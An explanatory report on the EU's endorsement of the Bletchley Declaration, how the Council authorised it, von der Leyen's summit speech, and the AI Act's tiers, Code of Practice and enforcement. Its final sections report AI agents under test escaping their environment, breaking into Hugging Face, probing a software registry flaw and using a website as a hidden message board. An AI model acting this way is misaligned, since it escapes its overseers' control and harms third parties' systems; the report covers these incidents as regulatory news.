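# The EU's endorsement of the Bletchley Declaration and what followed from it

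## What the EU endorsed at Bletchley Park, and who authorised it

The Bletchley Declaration is a non-binding statement about the risks of the most capable AI systems. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed it on 1 November 2023, the first day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The British government hosted the two-day summit, and about 150 government leaders and ministers, AI developers, academics, and people from civil society groups attended. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen represented the EU. According to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the aim was to identify next steps for the safe development of the most advanced models. Participants expected considerably more powerful models within a year and thought there was little time to act.

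By then the EU was well into writing its own binding law on AI. The Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted uses of AI by risk. It would ban a few uses, set strict duties for others, such as screening job applicants, and require little or nothing of the rest. The Parliament, whose members voters elect directly, and the Council, which consists of ministers from the 27 national governments, amend the Commission's proposals and must agree on one text. They usually do this in trilogues, which are negotiations that the Commission also attends. In autumn 2023 the AI Act was in trilogue, and the negotiators had yet to settle what it should require of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which companies build into many different products. So the question for the EU, unlike for most other participants, is what a non-binding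 text could add to a binding law that was already half written.

### The text

The central term in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), as published by the UK government, is frontier AI. The term covers highly capable general-purpose models, including foundation models, that could perform a wide variety of tasks. It also covers some narrow systems, built for a single purpose, whose capabilities could cause harm. A model that designs proteins might be one example. Both kinds count only if their capabilities "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models".

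This definition is loose. It sets no measure of capability or threshold of computing power, and it doesn't say who decides whether a particular model qualifies. The word "today's" is also ambiguous. It could mean November 2023, in which case the category would soon include many ordinary models, or it could mean whenever the definition is applied, in which case a model could drop out of the category without changing. This hardly matters in a statement of intent, but a law that attached duties to the category would have to settle it.

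The Bletchley Declaration attributes the danger to intentional misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning systems that do something other than what people wanted. It says these problems arise partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do, which makes their capabilities hard to predict. It singles out risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and adds that frontier systems may amplify disinformation. Its strongest warning, of the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", was endorsed by the United States, China and the EU.

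Earlier in the text, the same governments discuss AI already used in housing, employment, education and justice. They call fairness, bias, privacy, human oversight and similar concerns "critically important" too. Governments could endorse the Declaration without choosing between the two sets of concerns, but participants at the summit disagreed about which risks should come first, according to the UK government's summary.

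The governments affirm that companies developing frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, which they can meet through measures such as safety testing and evaluations. They also "encourage" developers to be as open as the context warrants about how they plan to measure, monitor and mitigate dangerous capabilities. No authority checks whether companies do this, and those that decline face no consequences.

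The governments set themselves a two-part agenda. They will identify safety risks of shared concern and build a common scientific understanding of them, which they will update as the models improve. They will also build "respective risk-based policies", which include more transparency from developers, evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing, and public-sector expertise.

"Respective" is the important word here. Each country makes its own policy, and the governments recognise that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". An earlier paragraph is just as accommodating. Countries should consider the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to governance and regulation, and this "could include", where appropriate, sorting AI into classes of risk. A European official could take that for a fair description of the AI Act.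 An official from a country with no plans to legislate could stop at "pro-innovation", "could" and "where appropriate", and then find in the next sentence a milder option, cooperation on common principles and codes of conduct. (The leaders of the G7 agreed on a voluntary code for AI developers that same week, which the European Commission praised in *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles*.)

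The summit discussions seem to have taken the same approach. Many participants affirmed that their systems could work together without "complete uniformity of domestic approaches", and they described their own: the AI Act, American voluntary measures and an executive order, China's governance framework, and a British white paper still awaiting the government's response. Several thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. The Declaration contains no such proposal, but the UK government listed the idea among the more ambitious policies for later meetings.

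A government could therefore keep to this part of the Declaration either by passing a law or by publishing guidance and waiting. The AI Act is consistent with the text, but so is nearly any policy that takes the risks into account, which is a reason for caution about presenting the Act as the EU's delivery on Bletchley.

### What "as a bloc" means

The Bletchley Declaration lists 29 names in alphabetical order under the heading "The countries represented were", with the European Union between China and France. The UK government's announcement, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), counts the EU among 28 countries in its opening summary but refers to 28 countries "as well as the EU" in the body. Only the second count matches the list. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

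Six of the EU's members are on the list in their own right: France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. The other 21 are connected to the Declaration only as members of the EU, which also endorsed it. Poland's government, for example, voted in the Council for the EU to endorse the text but did not endorse it in Poland's name, so nobody has endorsed it for Poland on subjects outside the EU's powers.

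Under a closing note, the Declaration's references to governments and countries "include international organisations acting in accordance with their legislative ...". The EU is the only such organisation on the list, so the drafters evidently had it in mind. The note makes the EU a "country" wherever the Declaration uses that word, so the passages on policy, research and cooperation apply to it. The note also limits what the EU takes on, because the EU holds only the powers its members have given it by treaty. Those powers cover rules for AI products on the single market, which are the subject of the AI Act. National security remains the responsibility of each member state, so the EU could not have promised the help of, say, the Dutch security services in testing a model for its uses in cyberattacks.

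### The vote in the Council

The Commission represents the EU abroad, but it needed the Council's approval to endorse the Declaration. It obtained that approval in six days.

The final version of the communiqué, as the Council's papers call the Declaration, went to the national delegations in a restricted document on 25 October 2023. The Austrian Parliament's public register lists that document as *Commission's intention to coordinate the Member States’ positions* (2023), and the full title adds that the Commission meant to endorse the communiqué on behalf of the EU. Another entry in the register, *Endorsement of the communiqué of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), shows that a second document went the same day to the Permanent Representatives Committee, where the member states' ambassadors to the EU or their deputies prepare the Council's decisions. It proposed a written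 procedure, which is a vote by correspondence.

The committee agreed to the endorsement without debate on Friday 27 October. The Council of the EU's *Summary Record Permanent Representatives Committee* (2023) lists it as item 36, in an annex of points for approval without discussion. Other non-binding texts passed in the same way that week, including a memorandum with Greenland on raw materials and a declaration on Earth observation. The endorsement was routine business, at least at that level, though delegations may have discussed the text in a working group beforehand. The AI Act was on the main agenda that same afternoon, when the Council's presidency reported on a trilogue held three days earlier. The two texts were separate items, and the minutes do not link them.

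That same Friday, the Council's secretariat sent out the Council of the EU's *Written procedure to approve the negotiations and endorse the communiqué* (2023), which asked each delegation whether it authorised "the approval of the negotiations and the endorsement of the communiqué" on behalf of the EU. Delegations had to answer yes or no by email by 17.00 Brussels time on Monday 30 October, which left them little more than one working day. Any government that wanted its own statement on file had to send it with the answer. According to the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2023), all delegations voted in favour. The summit opened on the Wednesday.

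### Why a non-binding text needed a vote at all

The rule comes from a dispute over Swiss financial contributions. Switzerland is outside the EU but has access to much of its single market, and in return it pays towards projects in newer member states. It could not accept a binding agreement on these payments, so the two sides used non-binding memoranda. Before Croatia joined the EU in 2013, the Council invited the Commission to hold talks on a further contribution. The Commission negotiated 45 million Swiss francs over five years, and in November 2013 two of its members signed for the EU, although member states had objected that the Council had not approved the result. The Council sued, and ten member states intervened on its side, including the United Kingdom, which later hosted the Bletchley summit.

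The Commission argued that the treaties make it the EU's representative abroad, and that signing a non-binding text in line with an existing Council position is only representation. The Court of Justice of the EU rejected this in *Council v Commission* (2016), Case C-660/13. It reasoned that before the EU signs an agreement, someone must judge where its interests lie and reconcile those that diverge, "irrespective of whether or not that agreement is binding". The Court regarded that as policy-making, which the treaties assign to the Council. An earlier mandate to negotiate is not enough, because nobody can know the final text when talks begin. The Court annulled the Commission's decision but kept its effects in place for the time being, to avoid harming relations with Switzerland.

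The judges had ruled only on signature. The Council's Legal Service concluded more broadly, in the Council of the EU's *Case before the Court of Justice of the European Union* (2016), that the Council must explicitly approve both the opening of talks and the signing of the result, for multilateral as well as bilateral texts. The Legal Service had represented the winning party, so it had an interest in a broad reading. But Verellen (2016), in the academic commentary *On Conferral, Institutional Balance and Non-binding International Agreements*, also concluded that the Council decides at both stages. To apply the ruling, the secretariats of the Council, the Commission and the EU's diplomatic service agreed on arrangements to get information and texts to the Council in time for it to decide, according to the Council of the EU's *Follow up to Judgment in Case C-660/13* (2017).

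This explains the odd wording of the Bletchley question, which combined the two approvals. When delegations approved "the negotiations", the text was already final. The Commission combined the steps again for the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. The Council of the EU's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement to sign* (2024) records the Commission's reason, which was that the organisers had told it only late that there would be documents to sign. A similar rush may well explain October 2023. Whatever the reason, national governments could only accept or reject the Declaration when they voted, and any influence they had on its wording must have come earlier.

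The Parliament had no part in the endorsement. The Council must consult it on a binding treaty or, in many fields, obtain its consent, but neither is required for a non-binding text. Verellen argued that the Parliament should have to consent to a non-binding agreement that makes policy in any field where domestic legislation needs its consent. The Court has not adopted that view. If it had, there would have been a good case for a parliamentary vote on the Bletchley Declaration, since the AI Act needed the Parliament's approval.

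The Declaration the Council approved is worded as a non-binding instrument. The European Union's *Reply to the questionnaire on the practice of States and international organisations* (2024) defines such an instrument as one that records an understanding without creating rights or binding obligations under international or domestic law, and without financial implications for any side. It adds that drafters should avoid words such as "shall", "agree", "undertake" and "commit". The Declaration follows this guidance, since its governments affirm, recognise, welcome, encourage and resolve.

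The EU declared political intentions to work more closely with the other participants on frontier risks and bring in further countries, to support an international network of safety research, to build policies suited to the risks, and to meet again in 2024. Dropping any of these would have been embarrassing but not unlawful. The EU holds that such non-binding instruments can carry "considerable political weight", though its main concern is that they multiply without serving any tangible goal.

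The vote covered only the communiqué, not the separate statement on testing models that the British chair issued on 2 November. It did not release any money, impose duties on any company, or give the Council's negotiators on the AI Act new instructions.

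## Von der Leyen's speech and the unfinished AI Act

Von der Leyen spoke at Bletchley Park on 2 November, the day after the EU endorsed the Declaration. The Commission published her text as *Remarks of President von der Leyen at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit* (2023) and marked it "as prepared", so her spoken words may have differed. She does not mention the Declaration in it, but she discusses the AI Act and, in some detail, a European AI Office that did not exist yet.

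### Lessons from older technologies

The text of the speech covers two sessions of the summit. In the session on priorities for AI safety, von der Leyen began with nuclear physics, which led to both nuclear energy and the atomic bomb. She concluded that AI needs independent scientists with the resources to evaluate its risks and the freedom to speak about them. The example fits this conclusion only loosely, since the scientists who built the bomb worked in military secrecy, and at best it illustrates what can happen without independence.

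Aviation was a better example for von der Leyen's purpose. She argued that flying became very safe because the industry publishes and investigates every error, acts on the recommendations, and treats reporting a mistake as responsible behaviour. She wanted worldwide AI safety standards in the same spirit. She also used cybersecurity to show the value of sharing information, since an early alert can stop an attack from spreading.

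Her next point, that complex algorithms "can never be exhaustively tested", matters more than the analogies. If she is right, a model can pass every test before release and still be dangerous. Somebody therefore has to notice and report problems that appear once people are using it, and developers have to act on them quickly.

In the session on frontier AI she turned these lessons into a framework with four pillars:

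- Independent scientists with the means to evaluate AI systems, including public funding and access to the best supercomputers. The EU, she noted, already gave start-ups and testers access to Lumi in Finland and Leonardo in Italy.
- Internationally accepted procedures and standards for testing AI safety.
- A standard procedure for reporting and following up every significant incident that results from errors or misuse.
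- An international system of alerts, with "trusted flaggers" supplying them.

The term "trusted flagger" probably comes from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, where it means an organisation whose reports of illegal content platforms must handle first. Von der Leyen did not say who the trusted flaggers for AI would be, who would receive their alerts, what the recipients would have to do, or which incidents would count as significant.

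Still, she was asking for more than she had in September, when she used her annual State of the Union speech to call for a global panel of scientists, technology companies and independent experts, similar to the UN's climate panel (ANSA, 2023). Such a panel assesses risks and leaves the response to governments, but incident reports and alerts are of little use unless an authority can act on them.

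### A backstop to self-regulation

Von der Leyen said that companies' responsibility should grow with the capability and risks of their models. The governments that signed the Declaration had affirmed something similar the day before, but she went further on the role of the state. She argued that public authorities are ultimately responsible for citizens' safety, so they must set binding rules and have powers to intervene, "as a complement and backstop to self regulation". Companies would still do most of the work of making models safe, and the authorities would step in when companies failed to do so. She compared the rules to motorway guardrails, which keep traffic on the road without stopping it, and presented the AI Act as a law of this kind.

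Von der Leyen intended the AI Office to be the authority behind the backstop. She said it could oversee the most advanced models, work with scientists, help to develop standards and testing practices, supplement companies' own investigations and tests, and act on alerts. It would enforce common rules for these models in all 27 member states. It should also cooperate with similar bodies abroad, including the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had just announced. She spoke mostly in the conditional because Parliament and Council had not yet agreed to create the office.

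Her text is the fullest public statement of the EU's position at the summit. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises the second day's roundtables without attributing any view to the EU. The UK government's *PM meeting with European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2023) covers her conversation that morning with Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister. They discussed Gaza, Ukraine and how to improve the world's understanding of frontier AI and its risks, and Sunak welcomed the EU's support for the Declaration. The British account does not mention the AI Act and the Commission's text does not mention the Declaration, so each side was evidently promoting its own project.

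### What was already on the table

The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no rules for foundation models, the usual name in 2023 for general-purpose AI models. In December 2022, days after the launch of ChatGPT, the Council adopted a position that concentrated on high-risk uses. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) points out that a company could have avoided the Council's rules by excluding such uses in its terms.

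Parliament had more time to react. In June 2023 it voted to impose duties on all providers of foundation models, however the models were used. Providers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks from their models to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They would have to involve independent experts in this work and document any risks they could not remove. Providers of models that generate text or images would also have to disclose that the output came from AI, guard against illegal content and publish summaries of the copyrighted training data.

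The compromise between these positions sorted models into tiers. At the trilogue of 2 and 3 October, the Commission orally suggested basic good practice, such as documentation and testing, for all foundation models, and evaluations or outside audits for those with a significant impact. Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023) reports this, relaying a newsletter's quotation from the news service Contexte. The account is indirect, but it is consistent with the next proposal. Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency, circulated a plan with transparency duties for all foundation models and further duties for "very capable" ones, according to the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023).

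The presidency's note of 17 October to the member states' ambassadors, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), also contains a plan for the AI Office. The office would enforce the rules for foundation models, demand documents from companies, investigate after alerts and, as a last resort, suspend a model. It would also develop tools for evaluating models and keep a register of approved outside testers, modelled on the trusted flaggers in the Digital Services Act. Nearly everything von der Leyen said about the office in her speech 16 days later is in this note. The presidency also listed a British proposal for an international testing framework among the efforts the office could support, so Britain's plans were part of the EU's discussion before the summit began.

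Just before the trilogue of 24 October, Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, told Fleming-Jones that the provision on foundation models would survive: "I don't see any scenario in which it disappears" (*EU AI Act trilogue to wrangle foundation models, governance issues*). After the trilogue, an agreement on tiers seemed close, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, and Parliament had given up its plan to impose the same duties on every model. The talks were at this stage when von der Leyen spoke.

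### Opposition from Paris, Berlin and Rome

On 5 November the Spanish presidency presented a draft that included the tiers. Two days later, according to Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), it proposed giving the Commission exclusive powers to investigate and sanction breaches of certain duties for foundation models. Then the talks broke down. At a technical meeting on 9 or 10 November (accounts differ), it emerged that large member states no longer wanted any rules for foundation models, and Parliament's side reportedly left early. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of Parliament, later put the Act's chances at that moment at "maybe 0% or 10%".

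On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper setting out their alternative, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. All three had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in their own names less than three weeks earlier.

*An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a paper by the governments of Italy, France and Germany, argues that the risks lie in the applications of AI and not in the technology itself, so the Act should regulate applications. The three governments oppose "un-tested norms" for foundation models, reject the tiers, and propose "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct instead. The mandatory part is a model card, a document in which the developer describes what a model can do, its limits, and the results of studies on bias and security. A governance body could check the cards. There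 would be no sanctions at first. Governments could add them later if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules, and only after an impact assessment.

The other motive was industrial, as the three governments wanted European companies to compete in what they called the global race of AI. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, told Reuters much the same in a story Euronews ran as *EU AI Act* (2023). The story also gives a reason for treating all providers alike: customers might trust smaller European companies less if the rules bound only the big, mostly American ones. Fortune (2023) pointed to Aleph Alpha, which the German government championed, and Mistral in France, whose cofounder Cédric O led its lobbying.

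The industrial argument is weaker against tiers than against uniform rules because, as Taylor Wessing notes, the stricter tier would mainly have applied to companies outside Europe. The governments may have feared that a European company would face the heavier duties just as it began to catch up, but their paper does not say so explicitly.

Critics mostly attacked the claim that the risks lie in applications. The Mozilla Foundation's *The AI Act foundation models from gridlock to go ahead* argued that some risks arise while a developer is building the model. If the rules covered only applications, a small company that put the model into its own product would be responsible for flaws it might be unable to fix. Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on foundation models, said that developers of these models often have the bargaining power to dictate contracts to the companies that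 use them. An alliance of small and medium-sized European technology companies also wanted duties for model developers, so European businesses were not united against Brussels. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who would chair the scientific report that the summit commissioned, said that exempting foundation models would go against the spirit of the Act.

The Stanford researchers also considered the cost of possible disclosures, such as a model's size and the computing power used to train it. They judged that most would cost very little because developers already have the information. Their estimates were informal and excluded lawyers' fees. They could not estimate the cost of the duties for the strictest tier, but expected it to be small compared with the cost of building a model in that tier.

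The reaction in Parliament was angrier. An unnamed official called the joint paper "a declaration of war", according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). But Parliament could not outvote the three governments, and Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) predicted that statutory rules on foundation models would not get a qualified majority in the Council while all three opposed them.

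The Commission proposed a compromise on 19 November. It kept the tiers, with computing power as the initial measure of systemic risk, and adopted the model cards. It also added codes of practice, which companies could follow to show compliance. Taylor Wessing found no mention of sanctions in this draft.

### The December deal and the AI Office

The final trilogue began on the afternoon of 6 December and ended shortly before midnight on 8 December. Agence Europe reported that the negotiators settled the rules for foundation models in the first 22 hours, then turned to police use of AI and other prohibitions. All general-purpose AI models would be subject to transparency duties, and those with systemic risk would be subject to further duties. The deal kept the codes that France, Germany and Italy wanted, as an aid to compliance with the law. Agence Europe thought Parliament's approach seemed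 to have prevailed. It did prevail in the choice of law over self-regulation, but the tiered duties were closer to what the Commission had suggested in October.

The Commission announced the result on 9 December in *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*. The AI Office would supervise and enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models, as von der Leyen had said at Bletchley. The most powerful models would be monitored for serious incidents. She had imagined an international alert system with trusted flaggers, but under the deal a panel of independent experts would alert the EU's own AI Office to systemic risks.

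Kutterer describes the office's tasks under the deal as overseeing the most advanced models, "fostering standards and testing practices", and enforcing common rules in all member states. Von der Leyen had used almost the same phrases in her speech. It is more likely that Commission officials supplied similar language for both than that the negotiators copied the speech. The Commission expected the office to become an "international reference point", a phrase that also appears in the Spanish presidency's note from before the summit.

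The speech mostly announced a position the Commission already held. The tiers, the office and its power to act on alerts were all under negotiation by mid-October, and von der Leyen herself said that talks on the office were under way. Her public support may have made it more awkward for the Commission to drop the office in November, but it did not stop three governments from opposing the rules the office was meant to enforce, or the Commission from proposing a weaker text.

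The summit as a whole more plausibly added to the pressure for a deal. Brando Benifei, Parliament's other lead negotiator, told the IAPP's conference in mid-November that "we feel the urge to come to an agreement", and mentioned the summit along with the American executive order and the G7 code. But the negotiators also had a deadline in the European elections of June 2024. The G7 code also helped the argument for self-regulation, since France, Germany and Italy cited the G7's principles as a basis for it. The Commission's December announcement mentioned the G7 and four other international forums, but not Bletchley.

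The Declaration may have slightly influenced the Act's text. Kutterer reports that the December draft contains a recital, an explanatory paragraph that creates no duties, which refers to international attention to intentional misuse and problems of control. The governments that endorsed the Declaration had named the same two sources of danger.

On 24 January 2024, before the Act became law, the Commission adopted a decision to establish the office, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*. At that point France and Germany were still pressing for lighter rules on the most powerful models. Germany accepted the deal on 30 January, after the liberal party in its coalition dropped its objections. France followed once it had secured regular updates of the threshold for systemic risk and a reference to business secrecy. The ambassadors approved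 the deal unanimously on 2 February.

France then offered to host the office. Its finance ministry acknowledged that the office was a Commission service, not a separate agency, but said France intended to be "very closely involved" in its work wherever it was based. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, a 2026 amendment to the Act clarified the office's authority over AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, with exceptions for areas such as policing and finance.

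## The AI Act's rules for the most capable models

The recital that Kutterer noticed in the December 2023 draft survived into the final law. The European Commission's *Recital 110* says that "international approaches" have so far identified a need to watch for deliberate misuse and for "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The Bletchley Declaration describes both dangers in exactly the same words, so the phrases were evidently copied from it.

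The rest of the recital's list comes from elsewhere. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, offensive hacking, models that control physical systems, models that copy themselves or train other models, bias, disinformation, and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. The G7's code of conduct of 30 October 2023 lists these risks in the same order and in largely the same phrases. The White House had already used a shorter version in July 2023, in the voluntary commitments it obtained from seven American AI companies.

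The copied phrase is good evidence that whoever drafted the recital had a copy of the Declaration, or of the version that national delegations received on 25 October, but it is weak evidence that the summit shaped the rules. The tiers were already under negotiation in October, and the phrase adds nothing to developers' duties. A recital creates no duties, although judges may use it to interpret the articles.

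A second resemblance appears in an article that does have legal effect. The strictest duties depend on whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models" (quoted in Carey, 2025, *Regulating Uncertainty*). This is very close to the Declaration's definition of frontier AI. But the British government had already defined frontier AI in almost these words in its papers for the summit, so the Act's drafters could have found the wording without the Declaration. They also left out the narrow systems that the Declaration includes, so a specialised model for designing proteins would fall outside the Act's rules on systemic risk, however dangerous it was.

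### A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations

The most advanced models keep changing, so the Act adds a number to this comparison. An example shows how it works.

Suppose a company trains a language model with 250 billion parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) on 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the total is 6 × (2.5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 3 × 10^25 operations.

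Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. This model passes that threshold a third of the way through training. Under Article 52, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. A company that has reserved the computers for such a run knows in advance that it will reach the threshold, so the notification may well be due before training starts.

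The company can try to rebut the presumption. It has to show that the model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Perhaps the run went badly, and the model performs far below others of its size. The Commission decides whether the argument is good enough. If it isn't, the company has four duties under Article 55:

- It must evaluate the model, which includes attacking it to find its weaknesses, and document the results.
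- It must assess systemic risks at EU level and reduce them.
- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures.
- It must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

These rules add to the duties of every provider of a general-purpose model. According to Kutterer, all providers must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Carey notes that many developers were already doing much of the documentation.

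The presumption would not cover a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations, but the duties could still apply, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It can consider the model's size, training data, autonomy and reach. Under the 2023 deal, it would presume that a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU has a high impact. Designation matters because computing power is only a proxy for what a model can do. Kutterer expected the proxy to become less precise as technology improved, and the Commission can amend the threshold for that reason.

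### What makes a risk systemic

The definitions behind the number are close to circular. A model belongs in the stricter tier if it has high-impact capabilities, because such models may pose systemic risks. A systemic risk, in turn, is a large-scale risk specific to high-impact capabilities, so neither term gives a regulator an independent test of the other. Kutterer, writing about the provisional deal, wanted more clarity on what makes a risk systemic and on the benchmarks that would identify a high-impact model.

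Carey goes further, arguing that "systemic risk" in the Act stands in for uncertainty about what these models might do and is not a measurable category. Lawmakers borrowed the term from finance, where it means the risk that one institution's failure will bring down others connected to it. Finance has well-documented cases, such as the mortgage crisis of 2008. The risks of general-purpose AI are more speculative, and many arise from how a model interacts with society, not from failures inside a connected system.

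Carey sees three consequences. The law makes the uncertainty permanent. It leaves developers to decide much of what counts as a systemic risk. And it recognises the risk in the model but may miss it in the finished product, because a product built on a risky model can avoid close oversight unless its use falls into one of the Act's high-risk categories. He also dislikes the all-or-nothing classification, because the law is supposed to match duties to the degree of risk.

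He doesn't conclude that the models should go unregulated. Lawmakers probably couldn't have avoided the first problem altogether, since a closed list of harms would have been easier to apply in court but would probably have gone out of date within a few years. The second problem seems more serious. A developer knows more about its model than the AI Office does and has a commercial interest in finding the risks acceptable, so it matters a great deal whether anybody can check its judgement.

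### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is only a few lines long and leaves unclear how much evaluation is enough. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, is meant to clarify such points. Its first two chapters cover transparency and copyright. The third, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk.

Companies that sign the third chapter must set out in advance which risks they will accept and what they will do when a model approaches that limit. They must examine at least four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. They must send the AI Office a report on each model and, with some exceptions, bring in outside evaluators. The Code also sets specific deadlines for reports due "without undue delay". The first report on a serious cybersecurity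 breach, for example, is due within five days.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code in the summer of 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act. A provider that doesn't sign the Code has to show the Commission that it complies by other means, which may be more work.

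### Three of von der Leyen's pillars, three years on

In her speech at the summit, von der Leyen had asked for independent scientists, a standard procedure for reporting incidents, and a system of alerts. All three are in the Act in some form.

The scientists sit on a panel, set up under Article 68, that advises the AI Office on the risks of general-purpose models. The panel should have begun work on 2 August 2025, but the law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported a delay, and the Commission was still taking applications from experts that September. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026), published the day after enforcement began, states that the panel has 60 members and "recently held its first meeting". By then the Commission had also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser to help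 with testing and evaluation.

Under Article 90, the panel, which the Commission appointed, can also send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. It can do so if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the stricter tier but has not been placed there. The office can then use its powers to investigate.

When enforcement began, the office also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI providers and another for companies that build products on another provider's model. People with inside knowledge may well notice a problem before a panel of academics does.

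Incident reporting is the pillar that companies have already tested. Von der Leyen's comparison with aviation depends on AI companies knowing what they have to report, as airlines and pilots do, but what they have to report is still in dispute.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but for a year the Commission could do little to a company that ignored them. It gained the powers to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines on 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

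The AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to reduce a risk. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also shut a company out of the EU market, which could cost a large developer more than the fine.

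Few people are available to use these powers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. Days later McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reported for the Associated Press that the office was adding 38 people. But at the end of September the New York Times still put the AI safety unit at about 40, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules. These numbers are hard to reconcile, though the recruits may not have arrived by then, they may work in other units, or the reporters may have counted some of the same people. In any of these cases, a few dozen officials supervise companies that can each assign far more people to the same questions.

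The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests ended a very cooperative period.

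Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked developers how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen would not name the companies, but she said some providers had received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. This first round also covered copyright, and more than 30 companies had to answer questions about it. A company that doesn't answer can expect a second request and then a fine.

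### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a few weeks before the Commission's powers began, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

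The complaint needs some qualification, because Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms that OpenAI did report the break-in to the AI Office. It is unclear whether the report came before the blog post. If it came afterwards, Benifei was right about the sequence, but the duty to report still had some effect.

Two other incidents give a better reason for concern. In September, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and had tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the company had filed no formal incident report. The company also had not reported the second incident, in which its agents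 used a German-language website as an improvised message board. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly.

The Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An attempted intrusion that does no visible damage fits none of these very well, even if it shows that a developer has lost control of its AI agents. In aviation, by contrast, reports of near misses are among the most useful.

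It is also uncertain how far the Act covers accidents during testing. According to Uuk's summary, the New York Times called the break-in a murky area for enforcement because the Act generally exempts tests a company runs before releasing a model. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI did have to report this incident but that companies may not have to report future ones.

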